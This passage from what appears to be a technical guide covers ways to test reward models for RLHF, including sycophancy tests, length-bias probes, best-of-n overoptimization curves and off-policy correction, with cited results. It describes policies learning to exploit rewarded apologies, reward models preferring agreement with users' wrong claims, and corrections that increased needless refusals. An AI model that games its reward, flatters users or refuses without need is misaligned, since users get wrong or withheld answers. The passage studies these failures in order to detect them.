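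This test favors WildReward because the labels came from the same process as WildReward's training data. Scores from randomly chosen users would fix this. A model can also do well on the test by recognizing which prompts tend to get complaints, without judging the responses. Comparing only prompts on the same topic and of similar difficulty would reduce this problem.

### Good responses that users punish

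Average accuracy can hide failures on responses that are correct but unwelcome. The developer should build separate test sets for sound refusals, clarifying questions and corrections of the user's mistakes, and have experts choose the better response.

Each test set in which an unwelcome behavior is right needs a counterpart in which it is wrong. The correction that led WildReward to accept sound refusals also led it to prefer needless ones more often. A test of sound refusals alone would have missed this. Likewise, a test of clarifying questions should include requests clear enough to answer without one.

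In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models score unwelcome corrections. Four were close to the state of the art, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. The researchers used only questions on which the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then gave a higher score to agreeing with the user 24 to 63% of the time, and one of the newer models did so 58% of the time.

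They also found that the models penalized honest uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt.

If a reward model fails these tests, the developer should check how randomly chosen users score the same responses. If these users score the responses fairly, the training data probably overrepresented annoyed users. If they also mark down sound refusals, reweighting the training data won't help, because users sincerely dislike those refusals. The developer then has to decide whose judgment should count, and perhaps use expert labels or a separate safety reward.

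### Features that attract reactions

A reward model may also have learned to reward farewells, apologies, exclamation marks or length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that gave high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy learned to exploit this.

The developer can test for leftover distortion by writing two versions of each response that differ only in the feature and comparing their rewards. Even a difference of 0.1 matters when β is low, as shown earlier.

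Fein and colleagues ran this test for length. For each math problem, they used a correct answer of about 171 words, a wordier version of about 477 words, and a wrong answer of about 184 words. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer over the wrong one much more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for length. So the developer should repeat the test after every correction and look for a bias in either direction.

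Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged each model's internal activations for wordy answers and for concise ones, took the difference, and removed that direction from the activations before the model calculated the reward. When the models chose the best of 64 answers to math problems, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method failed for agreement with users because it couldn't reduce harmful agreement without reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

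If volunteers reward a feature but randomly chosen users don't, the cause is probably selection. If assigned raters reward it too, the developer should look at the instructions and the format. If only some raters reward it, they may have different tastes.

### Results by rater group

An overall accuracy of 70% could mean 80% for two-thirds of raters and 50%, no better than guessing, for the rest. The developer should calculate accuracy and calibration separately for each group, using responses that all the groups have judged.

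Demographics predict ratings poorly, so it makes more sense to group people by how they rate. The developer could compare people who often leave feedback with people who rarely do, or people who usually prefer long answers with people who usually prefer short ones. The data used to form these groups should be separate from the data used to compare them, or chance differences will look like real ones.

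Low accuracy for one group suggests that its members want something different, especially if they agree with one another. The developer should then consider separate rewards or another rule for combining raters. If accuracy is similar but the same gap in reward predicts different preference strengths in each group, the groups probably have different cut points. If the model does worst on people who rarely leave feedback, the training data may contain too few of their judgments.

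### Choosing the best of more and more responses

These tests use a fixed set of responses, but training a policy favors responses that the reward model overrates. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, imitates this effect with less compute. The developer raises n in steps and has people judge the responses chosen at each step. If quality falls as n grows while the reward keeps rising, the developer is over-optimizing the reward.

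Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized against the smaller models, the large model's score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, its gain under best-of-n was close to

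d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the KL penalty). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). The formula was fitted to results up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted those up to n = 60,000.

Their training labels had no selection, cut points or disagreement, so over-optimization alone doesn't show that ratings were distorted. But the shape of the curve can help identify distortion. Suppose the policy's responses are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100. One reward model is accurate except that it gives the top 30% the same score. Another is accurate except that it gives its highest score to the 1% of responses with an empty farewell, whose quality is 20. The table shows the average quality of the chosen response.

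| n | Accurate reward | Top 30% tied | 1% overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 80 | 78 | 78 |
| 16 | 94 | 85 | 83 |
| 64 | 98 | 85 | 61 |
| 256 | over 99 | 85 | 26 |

The second model has a pairwise accuracy of 95.5%, counting ties as half right, and the third has 98.4%. The third model is more accurate but much worse at high n.

A curve that levels off early suggests that the scores are crowded at the top, so the developer should collect comparisons between good responses. *Chasing the Tail* calculates that correctly ranking just the top 10% of responses is enough to come close to the best possible win rate under moderate optimization. A curve that falls suggests a systematic error, so the developer should read the chosen responses to see what they share and check whether volunteers or assigned raters rewarded that feature.

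Later work helps with choosing the range of n. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers whose rewards follow normal distributions. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n = exp(D² / (2S²))

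where D is the difference between the averages and S is the difference between the standard deviations. If D is 1 and S is 0.5, this happens at about n = 7. If S is 0.25, it happens at about 3,000, so a test that stopped at 64 would miss it.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. The theorem is too general, because quality can change direction twice if it rises, falls and rises again as the reward increases. The developer should therefore test several values of n beyond the first drop.

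A developer can also change the rule for choosing the best response. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on math problems rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-n, but kept rising under a more pessimistic rule. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that ordinary best-of-n can achieve an optimal win rate if the developer tunes n. Tuning n again requires an independent measure of quality.

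That measure should come from assigned raters or randomly chosen users, since a second reward model trained on the same feedback would probably share the first one's errors. Judging 300 prompts at five values of n takes a manageable 1,500 comparisons with an ordinary response and gives each win rate a standard error of about three percentage points.

### Raising the weight on the reward

Best-of-n sampling can't detect stretched or compressed gaps between rewards, because the winner depends only on their order. To find these distortions, the developer has to train a few small policies with progressively lower values of β and have people judge each one. If the reward combines several signals, the developer can instead raise the weight of the suspected signal, as Meta did with hearts.

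Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for the same improvement. They recommend against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, and it is better to compare them at the same average reward. If quality stays high under best-of-n but falls in the trained policies, the gaps between the reward model's scores may be wrong, and the developer should revisit the loss or the raters' cut points.

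The trained policy may also produce responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. To check, the developer can collect new comparisons of the trained policy's responses. If the reward model is much less accurate on these than on comparisons of the original policy's responses, it needs training data closer to what the policy now produces.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) try to avoid collecting new labels. They pause training, give more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy is more likely to produce, and retrain the reward model. In a summarization task judged by a reward model, this raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%.

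Part of the gain came from also measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding the reweighting raised it to 68.6% after one round of retraining and 71.7% after two. The method keeps the original labels, so if volunteers favored farewells, the retrained model will probably reward them too.
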